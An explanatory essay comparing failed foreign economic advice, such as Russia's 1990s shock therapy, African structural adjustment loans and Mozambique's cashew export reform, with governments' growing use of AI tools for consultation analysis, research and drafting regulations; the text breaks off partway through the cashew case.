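# What Failed Foreign Policy Advice Teaches AI Systems That Advise Governments

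## What imported policy advice is, and how governments now use AI for advice

Imported policy advice is advice whose authors, models or evidence come from outside the country that the policy will affect. Finance ministries, especially in poor or indebted countries, have relied on it for generations. Most of it has drawn little attention, but a few cases became notorious. Russia's market reforms of the 1990s, the loan programmes for African governments in the 1980s and 1990s, and the rescue of Greece in 2010 all followed confident outside advice and went worse than the advisers expected. Officials now also ask policy questions of AI systems, which a handful of companies build and sell worldwide. Such a system is an AI adviser whenever officials use its output to analyse, draft or choose policy, even if it has no formal role.

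### Who gives the advice and how it takes effect

The best-known outside advisers are lenders. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that cannot pay their foreign bills, the World Bank lends for development, and both send economists to advise the borrower on what to change. Resident advisers are economists whom a donor government, foundation or university pays to work in a ministry for a year or more, where they attend meetings and write memos. Consulting firms sell a similar service under contract, often a report or draft law due by a set date. These roles overlap. For example, a lender may pay for the consultant who writes a law that the lender then requires.

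An adviser who can only persuade depends on the minister's trust. The minister can ask someone else or reject the advice, but a famous economist with a clear plan has an advantage over a ministry that lacks the staff and data to develop its own.

Loans add pressure to follow advice. Conditionality means the policy changes a borrower must make to receive a loan. For example, a lender might hold back the second instalment until the government ends its fuel subsidy. Some lenders want the changes before they pay anything, while the IMF has traditionally made the first payment on the basis of promises and then reviewed progress before paying more. The minister can still refuse, but a government that is weeks from running out of foreign currency would then lose money it urgently needs. This is why lenders themselves care about ownership, which means a government's own commitment to a policy rather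 than compliance with a lender's demand. A government has ownership if it ends the subsidy because it wants the money for schools, but not if it ends the subsidy just before the lender's review and restores it just after.

Outsiders can also draft a government's laws and official letters. A borrower's letter of intent to the IMF, which lists what the government undertakes to do, is formally the government's own document, yet IMF staff have often drafted it. Whoever writes the first version of a law or letter settles many small questions that nobody later reopens, especially when the ministry has few lawyers and a deadline. Drafting is the hardest way of giving advice to see from outside, because the finished text carries the government's name.

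### The measures that outside economists recommended

Much imported economic advice since the 1980s has drawn on a short list of measures. Stabilisation means cutting deficits and money growth to stop high inflation or a payments crisis. In 1985, for example, Bolivia froze public-sector pay and raised fuel prices to end hyperinflation. Liberalisation means removing state controls on prices, trade or capital, as Poland did when it lifted most of its price controls on 1 January 1990. Privatisation means moving state property into private hands, as Britain did when it sold just over half of British Telecom in 1984. Economists call it shock therapy when a government does all of this quickly and together, and structural adjustment when the IMF and World Bank tie their loans to changes in a borrower's economic policy.

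The measures differ in what they require of a country. A central bank can stop printing money within weeks, but selling factories requires working courts, reliable share registers and auctions that insiders cannot rig. An economist visiting for two weeks may not be able to tell whether a country has these.

### What "failed" means

Advice counts as failed here if it missed its own stated aims or if its costs exceeded what its advisers forecast. This test doesn't depend on whether the aims were good, so supporters and opponents of privatisation can both check whether a sale raised the revenue its advisers promised.

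Home-grown policy can fail in the same way, and a British example shows how the test works. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, paid them partly by results, and forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. The reform failed on both counts: although the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, a 22% rise in reoffences per reoffender outweighed the gain, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million.

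The test's weakness is that advice with no figures or dates can hardly fail it. Gilbert, who has worked in the British government, described policymakers who avoid measurable outcomes for that reason, choosing timescales so long that everyone responsible has moved on before anyone can judge the results. An adviser whose published forecast proves wrong looks worse than one who never made a forecast, but may deserve more credit.

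A bad outcome does not by itself show that the advice was bad. Governments usually turn to the IMF when they are in trouble, so countries that take its advice would do worse than others on average even if the advice were excellent. A government may carry out only half of a plan whose parts depend on one another. A war or a collapse in export prices may undo a sensible programme. Sometimes the advice involves a reasonable risk that turns out badly.

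Judging policy advice means comparing the outcome with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the advice or under different advice. If output falls by 4% under a programme but would have fallen by 7% without it, the programme helped, even though people lived through a slump. Economists can't observe the 7% figure, so they estimate it from similar countries that chose differently or from the trend before the programme began, and they often disagree. A good outcome doesn't prove that the advice was good either, because an oil boom can raise output despite a bad plan.

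A flaw that people could see at the time is better evidence of bad advice, and the probation contracts had one. The ministry was paying for a result it could not measure, because reoffending data takes two years to arrive and nobody can trace a change in it to a particular company. According to Gilbert, anyone working directly in the field could have explained this. The ministry went ahead without a pilot and despite objections from probation staff.

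### What officials use AI for

Governments' most established use of AI for advice is sorting the public's replies to proposals. *Building better government*, a web page of the British government's Incubator for AI, estimates that central government receives around 23 million individual responses to consultation questions a year, and that analysing them by hand would take roughly 75,000 working days and £20 million. The unit's tool, Consult, groups responses into themes for analysts to study. The unit has tried it on 26 live consultations and reports that it consistently matched human performance. In the first, in Scotland, officials checked the themes and also read every response. They agreed with the tool most of the time, and the disagreements made almost no difference to how the themes ranked. The government has since used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water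 sector, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026).

Ranking themes correctly is a fairly easy standard for an AI summary of public comments, because the summary could meet it and still miss one letter among thousands that may point out a fatal legal flaw in the proposal. The risk is greater in the United States, where a court can strike down a regulation if the agency failed to answer a significant comment. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, doubted whether agencies can check an AI summary of a large comment file without redoing the work, and suggested running the tool on past rulemakings and comparing its summaries with what the agency's own staff had found. Agencies have used outside help to sort comments before. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation quoted in Government Executive's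 *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), recalled contractors who photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand.

Officials also use AI to find and test evidence. The Incubator's Parlex searches the record of parliamentary debates, questions and committee hearings, and Lex searches legislation. Parlex reached the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office in November 2025 and has over 700 active users. Britain's trade department has a tool that comes closer to giving advice. It checks submissions, the papers on which ministers base decisions, and unlike a search engine, it comments on whether an argument holds up. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) quotes a policy adviser who found that it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases", though this is one user's view, published on the department's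 own blog.

The United States has the most ambitious plans for drafting with AI. In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could write regulations. Staff who attended told ProPublica that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel later spoke of getting a draft from Gemini in 20 minutes and said of the rules, "We want good enough." One attendee recalled that the sample Gemini produced at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules govern the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines. ProPublica reported that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that had not yet been published.

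The number of such rules is unknown. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law, states that American agencies are using AI to write regulations. She adds that agencies do not acknowledge this for particular rules and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed.

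There is less evidence about officials who ask AI for options. Ascher argued that language models could do well at setting out competing views, arguing against a proposal and helping to structure a policymaker's thinking, but this does not show that agencies use them that way. The US Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal, which amounts to proposing policy. In Britain Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, as City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reported from records that New Scientist had obtained. The answer to such a question is a diagnosis, which usually narrows the choice of remedies. In a more extreme case, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether individual humanities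 grants fell under diversity programmes that officials meant to cut. Government Executive reported that they wanted each answer in fewer than 120 characters.

### Official tools and private chatbots

An official tool is one that a department has bought or built, checked for security and approved. Shanks (2026) stated in *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero*, a written answer to Parliament, that British ministers, special advisers and officials may use only approved tools for official business. This rules out the consumer versions of ChatGPT and its rivals unless a department has cleared them. The approved tools mostly use models from the same companies. Blake (2026) stated in *Treasury*, another written answer, that the Treasury's in-house system, HMT-GPT, is built on ChatGPT and Claude, from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The Incubator for AI once ran its own general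 chat tool, Redbox, for over 6,000 users, and retired it in 2025 as departments took up Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini.

Australia's rules for government use of AI depend on the type of information as well as the tool. Australian guidance, summarised in OECD's *Guidance on Government use of Public Generative AI Tools* (2026), allows staff to use public chatbots with government information that is neither classified nor sensitive.

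Ireland has been stricter. In June 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre recommended that public bodies not use generative AI to help design or draft government policy, and a department was still following that guidance in February 2025, according to a written parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2025). New guidelines in May 2025 were looser, accepting AI-written drafts of reports and listing policy analysis among the tasks that AI can support, according to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025). They still set limits. Sanchez-Graells, in *GenAI in the public sector*, read them as a default ban on generative AI that a public body has not contracted for. In August 2026 departments said that civil servants still may not use AI to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media, according to Hosford's *Government departments deny using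 AI to answer questions from TDs* (2026). Even so, there is pressure to use AI more. In November a paper for a cabinet committee presented AI as a reason to rethink how government operates, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026).

Rules of this kind do not stop private use. In *Using it, not trusting it*, O'Sullivan (2026) reported that 21% of 130 public sector staff surveyed in Scotland admitted to using personal, unapproved AI tools for work at least occasionally. Almost one in five of those who called their organisation's rules clear still used such tools. The sample is small and includes hospital and council staff as well as people who work on policy, so it does not show how much policy advice comes from private accounts. It does suggest that a count of official tools would miss some of it. Of the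 98 respondents who used approved tools, 94 used Copilot. Respondents rated their trust in AI at an average of 4.5 out of 10, and more than half used an approved tool every week.

When something goes wrong, a department that keeps logs can look up the answers an official got from its own system, but it has no such access to a chatbot on someone's phone.

### Why compare AI with foreign experts

Foreign experts and AI advisers both bring general knowledge that a ministry may lack, and both can sound surer than their evidence allows. Neither has to live in the country afterwards. Dooling groups AI with the contractors who write rules for American agencies, calling both "outside helpers" and arguing that each makes it harder to know who wrote a regulation. The most obvious difference is that an AI system has no loan to withhold, and what went wrong in Moscow or Athens need not go wrong again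 with software. But the older cases have a long record of results, and economists, auditors and the lenders themselves have argued for decades over what the advisers got wrong and whether anyone could have known. Most AI advice is too recent to have such a record, although South Africa has already withdrawn a draft AI policy.

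## Russia's rapid market reforms, 1992–1998

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, the Russian government inherited half-empty shops, hardly any foreign currency and a budget deficit that the Soviet state had covered by printing money. President Boris Yeltsin had already put Yegor Gaidar, a 35-year-old economist, in charge of the economy, and Anatoly Chubais, who was 36, in charge of selling state property. In October 1991, Yeltsin had told parliament that life would get worse for about six months, that prices would then fall, and that the economy would be stable by the autumn of 1992.

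### The advisers and their case for speed

Jeffrey Sachs, a Harvard economist who had advised Bolivia during its hyperinflation, began advising Gaidar's team in late 1991 with David Lipton. The two had helped design Poland's 1990 programme. Anders Åslund, a Swedish economist and former diplomat, worked alongside them. They advised Gaidar to free most prices at once, cut the deficit, restrain credit and let people exchange roubles for foreign currency. They also wanted Western governments to help finance the reforms with a fund to defend the rouble, a pause in payments on Soviet debts and money for social spending. Andrei Shleifer, a Moscow-born economist at Harvard, advised Chubais on privatisation.

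They argued that freeing prices would bring goods back to the shops, which were empty because the state set prices so low that producers preferred to hoard or barter. Prices would jump, because households held more roubles than they could spend on the goods available, but they would jump only once if the government stopped printing money. To do that, the government had to stop subsidising loss-making factories, whose directors would keep lobbying for rescue as long as the state owned them. The factories therefore had to be privatised quickly too. Shleifer, Maxim Boycko and Robert Vishny later argued that politicians would find it harder to direct and subsidise a firm with private owners, even if those owners ran it badly.

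The reformers also had political reasons to move quickly. Parliament had given Yeltsin emergency powers over the economy for only one year. Factory managers were already moving state assets into their own companies, so waiting would not have kept the property in public hands. Gradual reform also had a poor reputation in Moscow, because Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened control over state firms in the late 1980s without freeing prices, and shortages had worsened.

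### From free prices to default

On 2 January 1992 Gaidar freed about 90% of retail prices, leaving energy, rents and a few staples under control. Goods returned to shops within weeks, but prices rose by 245% in January. Monthly inflation then fell to about 9% by August. By that time the central bank, which answered to parliament and had a new chairman, Viktor Gerashchenko, was lending freely to factories and farms. Inflation was back above 20% a month by October. Prices rose 26-fold over the year, so by the end of it 1,000 roubles in savings bought what 38 roubles had bought at the start. Parliament forced Gaidar out in December.

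Chubais stayed and continued privatisation. From October 1992 nearly every citizen could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares in a state company, put it into an investment fund or sell it. To get the scheme through parliament, Chubais let managers and workers buy 51% of their own firm cheaply, and about three-quarters of firms chose that option. About 15,000 firms had been privatised by the time the vouchers expired in mid-1994. Insiders owned most of the shares, and managers usually controlled the workers' votes. Shleifer had advised using vouchers and moving quickly. The large share for insiders was a political concession, which he defended as necessary to get anything done.

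Loans-for-shares, the most notorious sale, was a Russian idea. In 1995 the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that banks lend the government money and hold shares in its best companies as security. The banks could sell the shares if the government did not repay by September 1996, and it did not. Banks helped run the auctions, won them, often with bids just above the minimum, and sold the shares to their own affiliates. Menatep, for example, obtained 45% of the oil company Yukos for $159 million, and by mid-1997 the whole company had a market value of around $6 billion. Part of that gain was a reward for risk, because in 1995 the Communists looked likely to win the next presidential election and might have taken the companies back. Sachs, who had stopped advising the government in January 1994, condemned the scheme.

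By 1996 the central bank had inflation under control, but the budget was still in deficit. The government borrowed by selling short-term bonds. The Asian financial crisis and a fall in oil prices then frightened investors, who demanded ever higher interest. In July 1998 the IMF led a $22.6 billion rescue package and paid out $4.8 billion of it. On 17 August the government let the rouble fall and defaulted on its domestic bonds. By the end of the year a dollar cost more than three times as many roubles as before.

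Official figures show how far the results fell short of Yeltsin's forecast:

| Year | Change in output | Rise in consumer prices, December to December |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | −14.5% | 2,509% |
| 1993 | −8.7% | 840% |
| 1994 | −12.7% | 215% |
| 1995 | −4.1% | 131% |
| 1996 | −3.6% | 22% |
| 1997 | +1.4% | 11% |
| 1998 | −5.3% | 84% |

Output in 1998 was about 40% below its 1991 level. Steady growth began only in 1999, when a weak rouble and then higher oil prices helped Russian producers.

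### What the plan took for granted

Each step in the argument for rapid reform relied on an institution that Russia lacked or had only begun to build. Stopping inflation required one authority to control the money supply, but in early 1992 the central banks of fifteen former Soviet republics could all issue credit in roubles. The IMF at first supported keeping the shared currency, against the advice of Sachs and Åslund, and the rouble zone lasted until 1993.

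To cut off loss-making factories, Russia needed a way to close them. Its first bankruptcy law took effect in March 1993, but creditors rarely used it. Firms kept supplying one another without payment, and the central bank helped clear the resulting debts with new money.

Balancing the budget required tax collectors, which the Soviet state had little need for because it took revenue from the bank accounts of its own enterprises. Once those enterprises were private, many paid their taxes late, in goods or not at all, and by 1997 the federal government was collecting only about a tenth of national output in cash.

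Russia privatised firms before its courts or share registers could protect outside shareholders from managers. Its law on joint-stock companies came into force in January 1996, a year and a half after the privatisation vouchers expired. Until then, managers could often dilute other people's shares or strike them off the register. Managers who doubted that the courts would protect their own shares also had good reason to sell the firm's assets and move the money abroad.

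The advisers knew these institutions were weak. Shleifer and his co-authors expected new owners to demand good laws once they had property to protect. Some owners did, but the richest often gained more from a weak state whose officials they could influence.

### The dispute over deaths

Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in the late 1980s to 57.4 in 1994, the lowest on record, according to *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia*. For women, it fell to 71.7. Premature deaths among men rose 68%, from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, based on figures in *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*.

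In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) put much of the blame for rising death rates on mass privatisation. They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it moved at least a quarter of its large state firms into private hands within two years, through vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After adjusting for price and trade liberalisation, income and starting conditions, they found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in male death rates (95% confidence interval 7.9% to 17.7%). They suggested that unemployment was one way privatisation might have raised death rates. The association was not statistically significant in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a social organisation, such as a church or trade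 union.

Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, could not reliably reproduce the link between mass privatisation and higher mortality. In their letter to the Lancet, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), they recoded mass privatisation to match the published definition, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and accounted for each country's long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the link, and any two removed it. They also found no sign that privatisation had raised deaths across Russia's regions in the early 1990s. Stuckler, King and McKee (2010), replying under the same title, accused their critics of biologically implausible assumptions and basic errors of method. Whichever side made the better choices, the estimated effect is weak evidence because it depends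 so heavily on how the analyst codes a handful of countries.

*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared Russian towns rather than countries. It covered 20 towns that each depended on one big employer. In the ten "fast" towns, that employer had moved at least 90% of its shares into private hands within two years, and in the ten "slow" towns, less than half. The researchers matched the towns on eight measures, including earlier death rates, income and alcohol poisoning. Interviewers asked almost 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Of the men in the fast towns, 10.6% had died by the end of 1998, against 9.3% in the slow towns. After adjustment for drinking, smoking, education and other differences, men in the fast towns had a 13% higher death rate, with a confidence interval from 1% to 26%.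 The result for women was similar in size but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

This is the best evidence that fast privatisation increased deaths. The two groups of towns had similar death rates between 1985 and 1991, so the fast towns were probably not deadlier to begin with. But the lower end of the interval is close to zero, respondents had to remember how much a relative drank more than 20 years earlier, and three of the researchers had written the disputed 2009 paper. Even if the estimate is right, the 13% gap between fast and slow towns is small compared with the national increase of 68%, so something else must have caused most of the additional deaths among men.

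Alcohol is the main candidate for explaining the surge in deaths in the early 1990s. Gorbachev restricted alcohol sales from 1985, and deaths fell sharply until the campaign lapsed. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2013), in *The end of the Soviet Union's anti-alcohol campaign*, attributed a substantial share of the surge to the campaign's end. Their research paper, *The Gorbachev anti-alcohol campaign and Russia's mortality crisis*, used archival figures for Russia's regions from 1978 to 2000. On this account, many of the people who died in the early 1990s would have died a few years sooner without the campaign. But the reforms are partly connected to this explanation. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how the state gave up its controls on making and selling alcohol almost overnight, and cheap drink reached street kiosks just as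 people were losing jobs and savings. Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues (2023), in *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis*, later shifted the focus from the sale of factories to the decline of industry, which they connect with shock therapy.

### Why it went wrong, and what Poland and China can settle

Peter Murrell, an economist at the University of Maryland, and Joseph Stiglitz, who became chief economist of the World Bank in 1997, blamed missing institutions. Murrell argued in the early 1990s that firms and ministries hold working knowledge that reformers can destroy faster than they can replace it. Stiglitz argued in 1999 that quick privatisation without courts or competition had rewarded people for stripping companies of assets rather than building them. Murrell's argument deserves more credit as a forecast because he published it before the results were known.

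Sachs replied that Russia never followed his advice in full and that the West never provided the money it required. In April 1992 Western governments announced $24 billion in support, including a $6 billion fund to defend the rouble, but they never opened the fund. Poland had a $1 billion fund to defend its currency when its reforms began, and its official creditors later cancelled half of its debt to them.

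Åslund thought the reforms were too slow. The government still controlled energy prices, so a trader with the right permit could buy oil in Russia for a tiny fraction of the world price and sell it abroad. He estimated that these export profits equaled about 30% of national output in 1992, and argued that the people who made them used the money to block further reform.

In 2004, Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman questioned whether there had been a catastrophe. They argued that Soviet statistics had counted weapons and shoddy goods nobody wanted, that post-Soviet figures missed much unofficial business, and that Russia's corruption, inequality and financial crises were normal for a middle-income country such as Mexico or Argentina. They were probably right that official figures exaggerate the fall in living standards. But Russia could have been typical for its income and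 still have had a better option, and errors in the output figures don't explain the deaths. Shleifer was also judging a programme he had helped to design.

Poland is the obvious comparison because it took similar advice from two of the same people. Prices there rose by about 80% in January 1990, the first month without most controls, but monthly inflation fell to about 4% by March. Output fell by roughly 18% over two years before growing again in 1992. So freeing prices and tightening money quickly does not always lead to results like Russia's. Both sides can still cite Poland as evidence. It had the Western money that Sachs asked for, and it kept credit tighter than Russia did, as Åslund recommended. Stiglitz and Murrell can point to its pre-war commercial code, its private farms and its slow privatisation of large firms, most of which the state still owned in the mid-1990s.

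Poland's delay of mass privatisation also matters for the dispute over deaths. The World Bank blog post *Mass privatization and mortality* relayed an objection from The Economist that Poland had gone through shock therapy without Russia's rise in mortality. This is a good reply to anyone who blames shock therapy as a whole, but it does little to weaken the claim of Stuckler and colleagues, who blamed mass privatisation.

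China is a weaker test of whether gradual reform would have worked in Russia. From 1978 it let farmers sell what they grew above a quota, allowed market prices alongside planned ones, and kept most state firms under state ownership, and its economy grew by more than 9% a year for decades. But about 70% of Chinese workers were on farms when the reforms began, and they could move into new village factories without old factories having to close. In Russia the share was about 14%, and nearly everyone else already worked for the state. China's government also kept firm control of its officials, while Russia's could barely collect taxes. China shows that a planned economy can reform gradually and grow, which some advocates of rapid reform had doubted, but Russia probably couldn't have used China's method by January 1992. Ukraine, which started from a similar position to Russia's and reformed more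 slowly, had inflation above 10,000% in 1993 and a deeper slump than Russia.

These comparisons suggest that freeing prices was defensible, but privatising so quickly was much less so. Empty shops were an emergency, but privatising most factories could have waited until there was a company law. The strongest argument against waiting is that managers were already stealing the factories, but the voucher scheme left the same managers in charge.

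### Wayne Merry's dissent

Economists at the US embassy in Moscow, backed by the Treasury Department, held that radical reform was the only path and that democracy would follow, according to The Japan Times' *Where US-Russia relations went wrong* (2025). Political staff objected, warning that Russians would end up blaming America for their losses. The radical reformers did badly in the December 1993 election, and Vice President Al Gore arrived the next day with a delegation that had expected to celebrate.

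E. Wayne Merry, who ran the embassy's reporting on Russian domestic politics, argued against American policy in a 70-paragraph telegram, *Whose Russia Is It Anyway?* (Merry, 1994). He wrote that the United States should care whether Russia became a peaceful democracy but stay neutral on how it ran its economy. Russians wanted democracy of some kind, he wrote, but most thought the market belonged to speculators, and pushing the market on them would turn them against both. He said that few of the many American advisers had learned even basic facts about the country. Russian officials called them "assistance tourists", who rarely asked their hosts what Russia needed.

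Merry also argued that the government could not raise nearly enough revenue to meet even the legitimate demands on it. He described privatisation as "more the breakdown of central authority" than the creation of real private capital, and said it often meant theft by local bosses. He added that East Germany, which had received shock therapy with lavish funding from Bonn, would still need decades of support. That comparison weakens the argument that Western money would have saved the Russian programme.

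Colleagues in the economic section and the Treasury's representative would not approve Merry's text. Thirty years later, in *1994 Moscow Embassy Dissent Channel Message*, Merry recalled the Treasury representative's objection that "it would give Larry Summers a heart attack". Summers was then the senior Treasury official for international affairs. The ambassador, Thomas Pickering, offered to send the text through normal channels, marked as one person's view. Merry gave up on normal channels and on 28 March 1994 used the Dissent Channel, which American diplomats can use to send disagreements to the top of the State Department. Far fewer people read such messages, and Merry came to regret turning down Pickering's offer.

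The deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, sent the embassy a thoughtful private reply. The official answer did not reach Moscow until September, after Merry had left, and he first saw it in 2024. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington, it was a single page signed by Jim Steinberg, the head of policy planning. Steinberg accepted some of the criticism of American aid but rejected the separation of markets from democracy because he thought democracy needed markets. Policy did not change, and the State Department later refused Merry a copy of his own cable, arguing that its release might discourage other dissenters. The cable became public only after the Archive sued.

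Merry was right about the revenue problem, which contributed to the default of 1998, and about the theft and the resentment. He was less reliable on other points. He thought hyperinflation might be a greater danger in 1994 than before, but inflation fell that year. He cited Poland as a warning, although its economy had been growing for two years. His cable came more than two years after Gaidar freed prices and three months before the vouchers expired, so it could have influenced only later policies, such as loans-for-shares. Still, he had lived in Russia for almost six years and had seen problems that the Treasury's economists discounted. The clearance rules gave those economists a say over how many people would read the cable.

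### The case against Harvard and its advisers

Shleifer advised Chubais through the Harvard Institute for International Development, which the US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid to help Russia build a market economy. Shleifer directed the project from Harvard, and Jonathan Hay, a young American lawyer, ran it in Moscow. The work included helping design the rules for Russia's new securities markets, and the contract barred the advisers from investing in Russia.

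Harvard closed the institute in January 2000. That September, the US government sued Harvard, Shleifer, Hay and the two men's wives for $120 million. It alleged, among other things, that Shleifer and his wife had put $200,000 into Russian companies and $60,000 into Russian government bonds while he was advising (ABC News, *Feds Sue Harvard Over Russia Advisers*). Donald Stern, the US attorney who brought the case, said the United States had bargained for advisers free of conflicts and bias. The individual defendants denied wrongdoing.

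On 28 June 2004, Judge Douglas Woodlock ruled that Shleifer and Hay had conspired to defraud the United States by getting false claims paid, according to USAID's inspector general. Harvard had broken its contract by certifying that the project met its terms while the two men were investing. But the judge cleared the university of fraud. Harvard Magazine's *Russia Case Progresses* (2004) reports his reasoning that it was unreasonable to expect Harvard to have known its claims were false from "rumor-like allegations of impropriety and favoritism". Fraud carries triple damages, so each of the two men faced up to $104 million, compared with up to $34.8 million for Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper.

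They settled in August 2005 for a total of more than $31 million, according to Harvard Magazine's *Russia Case (and Dust) Settle*. Harvard paid $26.5 million of that and Shleifer $2 million. The university said in a statement that it was pleased with the resolution and did not mention either man, according to The Harvard Crimson. Shleifer kept his tenured post. The Crimson also reported that, while the investigation and the suit were under way, he won the John Bates Clark Medal, the main American prize for economists under 40, and received an endowed chair.

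The American government sued, alleging that it had paid false bills, and it received the settlement money. Russians harmed by the reforms had no claim in the case. The case does not show that the voucher scheme was bad advice, because the court never had to consider that question and honest advisers might have recommended the same scheme.

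## Structural adjustment in Africa and Mozambique's cashew trade

When Gaidar freed Russia's prices, African governments had already been following similar advice for more than a decade under structural adjustment loans from the IMF and the World Bank. Because dozens of countries took part, economists can look for patterns across them, which they cannot do with Russia alone. They have also studied individual reforms closely, and one of the best documented is Mozambique's decision to let traders export raw cashew nuts.

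### How adjustment lending worked

The World Bank had lent mainly for projects such as dams, roads and schools. In 1979 oil prices jumped, and many poor countries struggled to pay for their imports. Some of the Bank's economists worried that its social goals would slow growth too much, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Africa and the making of adjustment* (2008). The economics profession was also becoming more critical of state intervention, including the kind the Bank supported. Ernest Stern, who ran the Bank's operations, and its president, Robert McNamara, worked out a new type of loan that would pay for changes in policy. The board approved it in February 1980.

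According to Easterly's *What did structural adjustment adjust?* (2002), the loans were meant to help a borrower close the gap between its foreign earnings and its foreign spending while its economy kept growing. McNamara expected this to take three to five years.

In 1981 the World Bank published a report on Africa's slow growth, led by the American economist Elliot Berg. The Berg report put much of the blame on African governments. They kept their currencies overvalued, which made exporting unprofitable. State marketing boards paid farmers far less than the world price, while tariffs and subsidies protected inefficient factories in the cities. The report argued that farmers would grow and export more if governments let farm prices rise. A year earlier, African heads of state had adopted the Lagos Plan of Action, which instead stressed the legacy of colonialism and dependence on world markets,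 and called for more industry and self-reliance.

The loans followed the Berg report. A typical programme called for the government to devalue its currency, cut its deficit, raise the prices farmers received, lower trade barriers and reform or sell state companies. Côte d'Ivoire's first adjustment loan, in 1981, already covered most of this list. The IMF concentrated on deficits, inflation and the exchange rate, and the World Bank often wanted an IMF programme in place before it lent. A government that fell out with the IMF could therefore lose both sources of money.

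### Did the loans raise growth?

Easterly, who had worked at the World Bank, counted the adjustment loans made by the Bank and the IMF between 1980 and 1999. The 20 countries with the most loans received an average of 19 each, and Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire received 26 each. Income per person hardly grew in these 20 countries or in developing countries as a whole. None of the 20 reached the 3.3% annual growth that the Bank had projected in 1983 for developing countries. Of the 12 in Africa, only Ghana and Uganda had significant growth.

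Selection bias could make these figures misleading, because countries in trouble are the ones that borrow. Easterly compared these countries to hospital patients, who are sicker than people in the street although hospitals did not make them ill. But he added that a patient who keeps coming back has probably not had effective treatment. In 1992 the World Bank tried to correct for selection and estimated that adjustment loans raised growth in middle-income countries by four percentage points a year. Easterly applied this estimate to Mexico, which had 20 loans and grew by 0.4% a year per person. If the estimate were right, Mexican incomes would have shrunk by 3.6% a year for most of two decades without the loans, which is hard to believe.

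Selection can also make loans look better than they are. A government that is keen to reform may be more likely to borrow, and its economy may be more likely to grow. Przeworski and Vreeland (2000) tried to correct for this by modelling two decisions, the government's to ask for an IMF programme and the IMF's to grant it. They estimated that programmes lowered growth while they lasted. Countries grew faster after leaving a programme, but no faster than they would have grown without one, so they did not make up for the lost growth. Przeworski and Vreeland also found that governments turned to the IMF partly to shield themselves from the political consequences of unpopular policies.

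Easterly instead looked at factors that might bring a country more loans but had no obvious connection with its growth, such as American military aid or a past as a French colony. If loans raised growth, countries that got more of them because of these factors should have grown faster. The estimated effect was positive but tiny, and not statistically significant. The test is weak because the factors explained only about a fifth of the variation in lending, and because countries that receive military aid often have wars or hostile neighbours, which also affect growth.

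Barro and Lee, in *IMF Programs*, used a similar method, based on how countries voted at the United Nations and how much they traded with the IMF's main shareholders. They found that IMF lending had no significant effect on growth in the same five-year period and a negative effect in the next. In a more recent conference paper, Sadeh, Bitton and Reinsberg called the record on growth mixed, because some studies find that programmes do harm and others attribute the apparent harm to selection.

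Defenders of adjustment also argue that governments took the money and carried out only some of the reforms. Dreher (2004) separated the effects of the IMF's money, its advice and borrowers' compliance with its conditions. He found weak evidence that countries that complied did less badly, though programmes still reduced growth overall. Easterly accepted that many governments had not complied, but asked why the lenders kept making new loans to them. If the defenders are right, the recommended policies may not have been at fault, but the practice of paying governments to adopt them is still open to criticism.

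The number of loans a country received is a poor guide to which policies it followed, so these studies cannot show whether a particular piece of advice was good. The cashew case is better evidence because Mozambique carried out much of what the World Bank wanted.

### The argument for exporting raw cashews

In the 1960s Mozambique grew up to half of the world's cashews. Farmers sell the nuts raw, in shells that contain a corrosive liquid, and factories remove the shells to get the edible kernels. In 1978 the government banned the export of raw nuts to keep the country's factories supplied. Civil war then drove many farmers off their land and stopped new planting. Production fell from 240,000 tonnes in 1973 to 22,000 in 1989/90, according to *When Economic Reform Goes Wrong* (McMillan, Rodrik and Welch, 2002).

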